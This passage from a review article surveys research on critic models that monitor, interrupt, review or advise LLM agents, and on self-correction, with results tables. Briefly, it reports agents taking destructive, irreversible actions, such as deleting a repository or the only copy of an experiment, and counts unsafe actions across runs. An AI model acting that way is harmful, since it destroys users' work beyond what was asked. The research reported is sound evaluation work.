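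When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the software intervened using one of two methods. The rollback method undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. The warning method kept the action and added a message that the action might lead to failure and that the agent should reconsider. Agents had 15 actions per task, and the critic could intervene at most three times. The group ran each method with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities rescaled to reduce overconfidence, for four variants in total.

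| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
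| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

No variant beat the unaided agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. Even the best variants' results ranged from no change (GLM-4.7 on HotPotQA) to a 30-point loss (MiniMax-M2.1 on GAIA). With only 30 GAIA tasks, losses below about 12 points could be due to chance, but MiniMax-M2.1's losses were far larger.

The critic helped only on the household tasks of ALFWorld, where its warnings raised Qwen3-8B's success by 2.8 points (p = 0.014). The other two agents' gains there are within the range of chance. ALFWorld was also the only test domain from which the critic had never seen a run. The agents failed so often there that warnings could rescue many runs and spoil only a few, so the gain doesn't show that the critic judged ALFWorld runs better than others.

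A pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks had predicted the gain. Qwen3-8B failed 89.3% of the time without the critic. Rollbacks had a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%, so the expected change in success was

$$0.893\times0.12-0.107\times0.56=0.107-0.060=0.047,$$

or 4.7 points. The break-even failure rate was $0.56/(0.12+0.56)$, or 82%, and the agent was above it. On all 202 tasks, rollbacks added at most 2.1 points, so the pilot got the direction right but the size wrong. That isn't surprising with so few successes. If each pilot task ran three times, as in the main experiment, the rates correspond to about 16 rescued and 9 spoiled runs out of 150. Some of the spoiled runs were probably bad luck.

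For HotPotQA and GAIA together, the group reports these rates:

| Agent | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Break-even failure rate | Failure rate on HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 25% | 15% | 37% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 22% | 56% | 43% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 12% | 35% | 75% | 36% |

All three agents failed less often than their break-even rate, so the formula predicts harm. For HotPotQA it predicts losses of 3, 5 and 18 points, and the measured losses, averaged over the four variants, were 2, 5 and 27. But the rates are only approximate. The counts behind them include 58 rescued and 13 spoiled runs for GLM-4.7, a large net gain that doesn't appear in its success rates. For MiniMax, the group also reports 7.3 disrupted tasks for every recovered one, which fits that agent's loss better than the rates in the table do.

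### Why interrupting did harm

Vasudev and colleagues then varied the critic's settings and compared it with simple rules, using rollbacks for Qwen3-8B on HotPotQA.

| When the software intervened | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic's estimate passed 0.6 | 51.0% |
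| When the critic's estimate passed 0.7 | 54.0% |

At its usual threshold, the critic did only 2 points better than random interruptions at the same rate. Its high AUROC seems to have been little help in choosing when to interrupt. The AUROC pooled steps from only 21 test tasks, so much of it may reflect an ability to recognise hard tasks. Changing the threshold didn't help either, as success ranged from 43% to 54% for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9.

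A larger critic was no more accurate. With the same training settings, a version with 14 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.905, and the best of four versions reached 0.927. The group blames the narrow training data, which came from two benchmarks. It didn't test the larger critics in live runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a much stronger critic would have intervened better.

In one test, the agent's own model wrote a short explanation to replace the standard warning. This more detailed feedback raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its 57.0% without a critic, but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

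According to Vasudev and colleagues, every disruption they observed followed an interruption at one of the first two steps of a run that would otherwise have succeeded at once. Agents can answer many HotPotQA questions from memory. When asked which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, for example, Qwen3-8B had the answer immediately, but the critic interrupted. The agent then began to search, which triggered another interruption, and after 18 steps it had still not given an answer. For MiniMax, the share of HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

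Leaving the first steps alone, as the group recommends, isn't a general solution. On HotPotQA, where early interruptions did the harm, Qwen3-8B was still 4 points below its unaided score when interventions came only after step 5, although that gap could be chance. On ALFWorld, early interruptions produced the benefit, so the same rule removed it. Success was 4.3% with rollbacks and 5.8% with warnings, compared with 5.8% without a critic.

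Similar rates of interruption also affected the agents very differently. With raw probabilities, the critic interrupted GLM-4.7 about 2.5 times per task and MiniMax about 2.8 times. Under rollbacks on HotPotQA, GLM-4.7's score did not drop, while MiniMax's fell by 26 points.

A critic that predicted failure perfectly, and so intervened only in runs that were going to fail, would have raised HotPotQA success by only 7.7 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax. Choosing perfectly between two complete attempts would have added 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points, but would have required a second attempt. The first three figures are limits for this kind of rollback, and a critic that gave the agent useful information might exceed them.

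### Review before acceptance

A critic that reviews the work only after the agent has finished can't disrupt it partway through. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) compares 17 ways to check a coding agent's work. ("Harness" is another word for the scaffold.) The study used seven models: Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.7-Code and MiniMax-M2.5. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and from Terminal-Bench, where an agent solves tasks by typing commands.

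Thirteen of the designs only prompt the agent to check its own work. In the other four, a separate critic reviews the work. The critic is Qwen3.7-Plus, a general model without special training for the role. It starts with a fresh context, reads the task and the agent's changes, and can run its own tests in the agent's working environment, but it can't alter the work. The agent then revises its work based on the critic's findings. The table gives the average change in percentage points across the seven models.

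| Who checks, and when | Designs | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench | Cost relative to no added checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, told at the start | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–1.08× |
| Agent, reminded during the run | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–1.12× |
| Agent, when it tries to finish | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | up to 1.76× |
| Separate critic, before acceptance | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.25× |

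Any review gives the agent more time to work, so it is important to compare the critic designs with designs in which the agent checks itself. On Terminal-Bench, the best critic design beat the best self-checking design by 3.5 points. On SWE-bench the difference was only 0.4 points, but the self-checking design cost about one and a half times as much as an ordinary run, while review by the critic cost almost nothing extra.

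In the cases that Zhang and colleagues describe, the critic helped by finding a test that the agent had missed. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a text pattern that finds dates in a log file. It tested its pattern and declared the task finished. The critic tried a line in which the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed the date. In another task, Qwen3.7-Max translated a COBOL program into Python. The critic found that the new program wrote a minus sign where the original format had no room for one. Each agent fixed its fault and passed.

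Self-checking can also cause failures. When Qwen3.7-Max was told at the start of a task to verify its work, it deleted a repository to prepare for another test, which removed part of the deployment it had set up. It failed the task, but passed it without the instruction.

The critic didn't help every model. In 56 comparisons across four designs, seven models and two benchmarks, scores rose in 45, stayed the same in 6 and fell in 5. On SWE-bench, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Flash each lost 3.4 points under one design, and on Terminal-Bench, Kimi-K2.7-Code lost 1.2 under another. These losses are small. One run is worth slightly more than a point, so 3.4 points is about three runs. The SWE-bench average depends heavily on Kimi, which gained between 13.8 and 20.7 points. Without Kimi, the four designs' average gains drop from 3.9–6.6 points to 1.9–4.8.

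The choice of tasks probably makes the gains look larger than they would be on the full benchmarks. For Terminal-Bench, the group ran four of the seven models without added checks on all 89 tasks, then picked 31, a mix of tasks that the models usually solved, sometimes solved and usually failed. For SWE-bench, it began with 30 tasks sorted by how long people need to fix them, then used the agents' results to adjust the set so that it included tasks with room for improvement. A fixed set of hand-picked tasks is fair for comparing designs but less suitable for predicting how much a critic would add elsewhere.

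Two of the four designs also showed the critic the agent's full trajectory. This helped on Terminal-Bench, where average gains were 8.4 and 9.5 points with the trajectory and 5.9 and 6.9 without it. Results on SWE-bench were mixed, with gains of 6.1 and 3.9 points with the trajectory and 5.1 and 6.6 without it. On a third set of 18 visual tasks, such as games and interactive charts, human raters preferred the results of critics that had not seen the trajectory. Reading the trajectory raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43%, and Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving it out by default. A critic that can run the work itself needs the trajectory less than AgentRM's critic, which had only text.

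Additional rounds of review brought smaller gains. On Terminal-Bench, average success was 62.7% after one round, 65.6% after two and 66.1% after four. When the agent received the findings of four critics together, average success was 65.8%, at a lower total cost than four rounds. The effect again varied by model. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's success from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

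### Advice during a run

Interrupting a run can also work well. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small critics to advise coding agents every 5 or 10 steps. The critics, based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, learned to imitate advice written by Claude Opus 4.6. The 4B critic then trained on pairs of comments, learning to prefer the more correct and clearer one. The critics look for 12 kinds of error, such as repeated steps or a misunderstood problem. They give a sentence or two of general advice and leave the commands and code to the agent.

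The study, from June 2026, reports the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that six agents solved:

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic | Trained 8B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% | 31.4% |
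| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% | 29.4% |

With the better trained critic, each agent gained between 5.6 and 16.0 points. Each score with a critic comes from the better of the two intervals, which favours the critics slightly, but all six gains are far too large to be chance. The untrained critic lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 3.6 points. An untrained 8B critic that the group examined also gave poor advice. Almost every error it reported was a failure to verify, and it advised running a test script even when the agent hadn't set one up.

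Some of the benefit came from getting agents to finish. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a solution in 36% of its runs without a critic and in 83% with the 8B critic. The critic was instructed to recommend submission after step 100 of 150, so a simple timer might have achieved part of this increase. But GPT-OSS-120B already submitted in 95% of runs and still gained 14.4 points, so the advice must have done more than remind agents of the limit. In one run, an agent kept repeating an editing command that added the same method to a file. After the critic recommended rewriting the file another way, the agent solved the issue.

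These agents had a lot of room to improve. Stronger agents solve about three quarters of the same benchmark, and the experiment doesn't show whether a small critic would help them.

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trained a 4B critic on the effect of its advice. They stop an agent at a random point in a task, and the critic writes 16 different comments. The agent, whose weights never change, continues once after each comment. If $R_i$ is 1 when the run with comment $i$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the training signal for that comment is

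$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

with $\mu$ as the average of all 16 results and $\sigma$ as their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 runs succeed, each comment behind a success gets about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. A comment can get credit by luck, but over many tasks the critic should learn to write comments that help. Predicting failure earns nothing by itself.

The agent decides when to consult the critic, up to three times per task. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the trained critic raised success on new ALFWorld games from 23.8% to 49.7%, while an untrained critic of the same size lowered it to 20.2%. On MuSiQue, which asks questions that require several facts, the agent was given 20 passages that included the relevant ones, and the trained critic raised success from 21.6% to 46.9%.

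### Explaining the conflicting results

The simplest explanation, baseline success, accounts for only part of the conflict. Gandhi and colleagues' agents failed most of the time, as did the agents on ALFWorld, so a critic had few successful runs to disrupt. But on Zhang and colleagues' SWE-bench tasks, the agents succeeded 70.9% of the time without review, about as often as GLM-4.7 on HotPotQA, and review still added up to 6.6 points. To add 6.6 points when 29.1% of runs failed, the critic had to rescue at least $6.6/29.1$, or 23%, of the failing runs, even if it never spoiled a successful one. The critic must therefore have caused few disruptions.

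Timing probably explains much of this. The reviewing critic acts after the agent has an answer, the advising critics first give advice at step 5 or 10, and the critic from Polezhaev and colleagues acts only when the agent requests it. Only the critic from Vasudev and colleagues regularly interrupted agents that were about to give a correct answer.

A critic can also comment too late. *RIPPLE* (2026) reports an experiment that restarted coding agents from identical points and changed only the comment they received. Delaying the comment lowered recovery by 16.9 points. The best time to comment would be just after the first mistake, but current models are poor at finding that mistake. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in agent runs and asked six large models to find it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored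 highest on software engineering, at 26.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored highest on command-line tasks, at 32.3%. Accepting answers within three steps of the marked mistake raised the best scores to about 49% and 54%.

The judges also often raised false alarms. In software engineering, GPT-5.5 detected 82% of the runs with a mistake, but 39% of the runs it flagged had none. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 68% of the faulty runs. Either pattern would cause problems in a critic that interrupts.

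Review at the end of a run also comes too late to prevent some harm. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 runs, and three quarters of those actions were irreversible. For a booking agent, a check is most useful just before the purchase.

Access to evidence is another likely factor. The 0.6B critic could only give an agent a warning that it might fail, whereas the reviewing critic could supply a test that the work had just failed. Rahman and colleagues' data suggest why this matters. After a first mistake, 69.5% of runs never recovered. In each domain, the recovery rates of agents that noticed the mistake and agents that didn't were within two percentage points of each other. The type of task made a much larger difference. After a mistake, agents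 solved the task 72% of the time in software engineering, where tests and error messages show what is wrong, and 19% of the time on command-line tasks, which give less feedback.

This comparison is only suggestive, because the two domains differ in more than feedback, and Rahman and colleagues treat the recovery figures as preliminary. They also count a step as a mistake only if it leads away from a solution, which makes recovery look rarer than it would with a looser definition. Still, the comparison fits the harness study, where a critic with its own tests helped more on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-bench.

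Larger critics are not always better. Polezhaev and colleagues also used Kimi K3, a much larger model, as a critic without training it for the role. It raised Qwen3-4B's success on ALFWorld to 30.2%, compared with 49.7% with the trained 4B critic. When Kimi K3 critiqued its own work on MuSiQue, its success fell from 38.6% to 30.2%. But a stronger model does help when it has the right training or instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, giving only general advice, raised Qwen3-32B's success on SWE-bench to 26.8%, compared with 14.4% for the best small critic.

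The content of the criticism affects how often the agent recovers. In the matched restarts in *RIPPLE*, a full diagnosis with a direction for the repair raised recovery by 23.1 points compared with no comment. A generic comment of the same length and style raised it by 2.2 points, and one that pointed in the wrong direction lowered it by 14.2. Vasudev and colleagues' standard warning was similarly generic, which may be the main reason recovery rates after it were low.

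Very specific advice can replace the agent's own work. When Gandhi and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 suggest actual code, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 26.8% to 40.6%, but much of the improvement came from a stronger model doing the task. In 23 of 50 runs examined, the agent had copied more than 30% of its final code from the critic, compared with 1 of 50 when the critic was limited to general advice. Copying also exposes the agent to the critic's mistakes. In one run, Opus suggested that a new class might be needed, and the agent built 46 lines around it and failed.

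No experiment varied all these factors separately, so it is uncertain how much each one contributes. The matched restarts are the cleanest evidence, and they suggest that the content and timing of an intervention matter more than the accuracy of the alarm.

### Critics under unfamiliar conditions

Most of these results come from familiar conditions. The HotPotQA and GAIA tests used new questions, but the critic had been trained on other questions from the same benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues changed neither the tasks nor the tools, and their critic had no special training to compare the test conditions with. Conditions changed only in ALFWorld and in tests with new agents, new kinds of task or deliberately faulty observations.

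Critics seem to handle a new agent more easily than other changes. Gandhi and colleagues trained their critics on runs by only two models, CWM-32B and Qwen3-Next-80B, so the gains for the other five agents in their table show transfer to new agents. New programming languages were harder. The 8B critic, trained only on Python, raised the solve rate there by about 5 points for each of the two Qwen agents. On 300 issues in nine other languages, it added 2.0 points (from 9.7% to 11.7% and from 1.3% to 3.3%), or six more solved issues for each agent.

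Polezhaev and colleagues tested two critics trained on MuSiQue, one with supplied passages and the other with Wikipedia searches, on other kinds of tasks. These were DeepDive, which requires web research, and retail and airline tasks from a newer version of τ-bench.

| Agent | Task | No critic | Untrained Kimi K3 critic | Critic trained on passages | Critic trained on searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
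| Qwen3-4B | DeepDive | 27.0% | 27.3% | 29.1% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Retail | 44.7% | 40.3% | 45.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Airline | 31.3% | 27.5% | 37.5% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepDive | 48.8% | 41.8% | 44.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Retail | 50.3% | 59.7% | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Airline | 74.4% | 62.5% | 75.6% | 78.1% |

The critic trained on searches improved all six averages, and the one trained on passages improved five. This is the best evidence so far that advice can transfer to new tasks and a new agent at once, including airline service tasks much like the booking example. The test sets are small, with 64, 40 and 20 tasks and eight runs of each, so the individual gains of 1 to 4 points are weak evidence. The untrained Kimi K3 critic lowered success in four of the six cases.

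Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4B-parameter critic, to find mistakes, then used it to choose among finished runs. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench. Scout had been trained on runs from both benchmarks. In a new domain, biological data analysis, it raised success from 50.1% to 53.2% on BixBench, which was not used in training. Rahman and colleagues propose using Scout to interrupt live runs but haven't tested this.

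The test closest to the booking agent's empty list gives an agent outdated information. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld and, a quarter of the way through a task, replaced an observation with an older one or with a notice that it was unavailable. They then continued each run twice from the same state, once with a fresh look at the surroundings and once without. Because of this shared starting point, and because the model always picks the most probable words, random variation can't be mistaken for a rescue, as it can in separate runs.

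From these pairs, they trained a small router that decides whether to look again. It doesn't comment on the agent's work. It estimates the chance that the agent has received a faulty observation, the chance of success without a fresh look, $p_0$, and the chance with one, $p_1$. It then weighs a possible rescue against possible harm:

$$u=(1-p_0)\,p_1-\lambda\,p_0\,(1-p_1).$$

With $\lambda=1$, this reduces to $p_1-p_0$, the expected gain. A larger $\lambda$ makes the router less likely to intervene in runs that are going well. The router intervenes only if an error seems likely, the run seems likely to fail, and $u$ is high enough.

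Over 300 test runs, the success rate rose from 70.33% to 73.33%, a gain of nine successes. Seven of the nine came from the 75 runs in which the observation was two steps out of date. The router did not intervene in any run with correct observations. The gain is small, but this selectivity is encouraging. However, the router had trained on the same kinds of fault, so only the tasks were new to it.

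A critic can also keep working when conditions change, even if the agent still fails most of its tasks. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a critic that blocks tool calls containing invented details. On familiar tasks, the share of false blocks fell from 9.4% to 2.9% when the critic said exactly what was wrong instead of giving generic feedback. On unfamiliar tasks, the critic still raised the precision of the agent's tool parameters from 52.5% to 66.8%. But the agent completed only about 2% of those tasks, whichever method was used, because it lacked the ability to finish them.

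## Experiments on revision: self-criticism and feedback known to be correct

Correction can fail because the error isn't found, or because the model can't fix one that has been found. Agent experiments usually measure both together. Simpler experiments, in which a model answers a question and then revises its answer, can separate them. In some, the model criticises its own work, and in others it receives feedback known to be correct. Nearly all use familiar kinds of question, so they mostly show how well revision works before conditions change.

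### Early successes and what produced them

Two methods from March 2023 made self-correction popular. *Self-Refine* uses three prompts to have one model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it. The model repeats the last two steps until the draft meets a stopping condition. *Reflexion* is for agents that can try a task again. After each attempt, the model turns the result, such as a failed test, into a short written lesson that it reads before the next attempt. *Reflexion* reported gains of 22 percentage points on ALFWorld over 12 rounds, 20 on HotPotQA, and up to 11 on HumanEval, a set of Python problems.

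Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of this depended on outside help. A model answered a question, then reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the software checked each answer against the known correct one and stopped the revision once they matched. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

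| Model | Questions | First answer | Revised, software stops at the correct answer | Revised, no outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | n/a | 36.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | n/a | 36.5% |

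When the models revised their answers without outside help, every score fell. GPT-4 and Llama-2 answered only 200 questions per test, so GPT-4's 2-point loss could be due to chance, but the largest losses could not. On math questions, GPT-3.5 changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than it changed wrong answers to correct ones.

Random guessing could account for most of GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA when it received feedback known to be correct. Each question has five options, so a model that picked a new option at random after each rejection would fix a quarter of its errors in the first round and a third of the rest in the second, or half in total. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% it reached.

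A weak first prompt can also make revision look useful. On a task that requires a text to include certain words, revising with Self-Refine's prompts raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1% over seven calls to the model. When Huang, Chen and colleagues stated the requirements more fully in the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed research up to May 2024 and found that several well-known studies relied on correct answers for feedback or used worse prompts for the first answer than for the revision. On HotPotQA, Reflexion's feedback came from comparing the agent's answer with the correct one. Some of Self-Refine's prompts for the first answer contained examples with wrong labels, while its revision prompts were correct. Reflexion's results on games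 and code are sounder, because in real use an agent can get feedback from a game or a test.

Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks where checking is unusually easy, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Revision worked well with reliable outside feedback, so they concluded that the main difficulty was producing reliable feedback.

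*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) had reached a similar conclusion by testing error finding and correction separately. Models were poor at finding a logical mistake, but their accuracy rose when they were given its location. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble locating a mistake in a student's solution even when they were given a correct solution.

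### What has changed with reasoning models

The models in the 2023 experiments wrote an answer and stopped. Reasoning models check and revise their work within the trace, so they have often already reviewed an answer before anyone asks them to. Their training data encourages this habit. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, counted words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" in published training data. The median example in five ordinary collections contained none, while the medians in two large collections generated by reasoning models were 30 and 170.

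Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared revision methods on the CorrectBench benchmark. They used about 100 questions from each of seven datasets and averaged the results over several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The table shows the average change from an ordinary single answer on the five datasets that best allow comparison, which cover general knowledge and mathematics.

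| Method | Outside information | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no revision | No | +0.5 |
| RCI, review and rewrite | No | +0.3 |
| CoVe, check parts of the answer separately | No | +4.1 |
| Self-Refine | No | +5.2 |
| Reflexion without tools | No | −13.8 |
| Reflexion with tools | Yes | +5.2 |
| RARR, check against web searches | Yes | +4.2 |

The averages leave out GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Gains there were the largest, up to 22 points, but accuracy started at 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. That suggests a problem with the baseline.

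Self-Refine's gain conflicts with the earlier negative results. The newer models may be better at criticising themselves, but the extra computation may also contribute to the gain. CorrectBench's main comparison doesn't include a majority vote over the same number of answers, which can be a strong alternative. In a test by Huang, Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored 88.2% on GSM8K with a majority vote over nine answers, and 83.0% when three copies of the model debated using nine answers in total.

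Tie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models gain little from added revision, but their results are mixed. DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model because it learned from one, stayed near its original accuracy, while QwQ-32B improved on most datasets.

In the 2026 experiments described in the previous section, self-checking usually helped coding agents, but Kimi K3 did worse on MuSiQue when it criticised its own work. The claim that models can't correct themselves without help is therefore too strong for current models, but asking a model to check its answer again still doesn't reliably improve it.

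### Finding a mistake in one's own output

A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it doesn't apply knowledge it has. To separate these explanations, Tsui placed the same error in two positions. For example, the question is "What is 1 + 1?" and the wrong answer is 3. In one version, the wrong answer is the beginning of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. In the other, it is part of the user's message. The measure is

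$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{P(\text{correct final answer}\mid\text{error in own output})}{P(\text{correct final answer}\mid\text{error in user's message})}.$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error is its own instead of the user's. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering. The tests used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with inserted errors, and 448 problems with errors that language models had made. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

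Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models often had the knowledge needed to correct it. Part of the blind spot may arise simply because models usually stop after completing an answer but have to reply to a message, rather than because they fail to notice errors. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

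The effect was also much smaller for natural errors. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, so attributing those mistakes to the user would help little.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested a model whose recorded reasoning contained a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96. They either added nothing or repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. In every condition they asked the model to audit its reasoning, so the objection that nobody had requested a reply does not apply. The table shows how often the model explicitly rejected the claim.

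| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Repeated as user's message | Repeated as tool output | Repeated as memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B, mathematics (reasoning) | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |
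| Qwen3-30B, mathematics (reasoning) | 53% | 50% | 53% | 83% |

In ten of the 12 combinations of model and task, the best label made the model flag the claim significantly more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination had only 30 cases, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points. Choosing the best of several labels also inflates the gains somewhat, but the biggest differences are far too large to be chance. The two reasoning models flagged the claim fairly often without relabelling, and most labels helped them little.

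The baseline didn't repeat the claim, so some of the increase may come from pointing the model to the relevant sentence. Chen, Su and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-72B by repeating the claim inside plain brackets or tags, without attributing it to anyone. This helped, and adding the label helped further.

Relabelling mainly made errors visible. It didn't necessarily lead to more correct answers, because models that didn't flag the wrong claim often reached the right answer anyway. Flagged errors are still useful in an agent, because its scaffold can pause before an irreversible action. These results are also a reason to review work in a separate context, where even a copy of the same model would read it as somebody else's.

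### Repairing a mistake with a good hint

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) largely removed the problem of finding errors. A solver answered a question, and a checker compared its answer with the true one. If the answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini was given the true answer, and a full solution where one existed, and wrote feedback. The software hid the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The solver then tried again, for up to ten rounds in all. It never revised correct answers, so accuracy could not fall between rounds.

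The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, two Llama 4 models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks included GPQA and AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Even the best models then remained below the estimated ceiling, which is the accuracy a solver would reach if it made full use of the feedback. The gap was 15 to 25 points on AIME and 3 to 8 points on GPQA. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap there is about five to seven problems.

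Llama 4 Maverick improved more with detailed feedback than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. After ten rounds, it reached 73.3% on AIME with detailed feedback and 46.6% without it. On GPQA, it reached 96.5% and 85.9%. The 85.9% is surprisingly low, since a solver that ruled out each rejected option would always reach the right one by its fourth attempt. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found that on other multiple-choice tests, models often kept returning to the same one or two options.

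OpenAI's o4-mini classified the two Claude solvers' remaining errors on four tasks. It attributed between 63% and 100% of them to the solver's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. People agreed with its labels 96% of the time. But failure to use feedback could mean that the solver ignores a hint or that it understands the hint but can't do the mathematics, and these problems would need different remedies.

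Making the solver's output more random did little by itself. Sampling 25 answers and discarding those already rejected improved accuracy, though not to the ceiling. The solver's confidence, the familiarity of the subject and the number of reasoning steps didn't explain the failures. Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone can't explain the failures either.

One task, which resembles a change in conditions, required the solver to multiply five-digit numbers as though they were written in base 16. With feedback, both Claude models became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no model exceeded 20% under the unfamiliar rule after ten rounds. The feedback was also worse, because GPT-4.1 mini, which provided it, had trouble with the same rule. Even so, the solvers fell short of what that feedback should have allowed. An unfamiliar rule can therefore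 weaken both the critic's advice and the agent's ability to use it.

### Repairing a mistake with exact feedback

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (September 2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues used a program to write the feedback, which removed the remaining doubt about whether it was correct. Models wrote texts that had to meet fixed requirements. Exact-length tasks set a word count and some phrases to include. Lexical tasks required certain words, sometimes in certain positions, and compositional tasks combined a sentence count with forbidden words or limits on sentence length. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, for example that the text was 12 words too long. The model could revise up to eight times.

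The group tested 19 models on 480 cases of each type. For seven of them, the table shows the share of texts that met every requirement in the first draft and after up to eight revisions.

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% → 99.6% | 71.9% → 99.8% | 96.5% → 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% → 99.0% | 52.9% → 98.8% | 98.5% → 99.2% | 99.0% |
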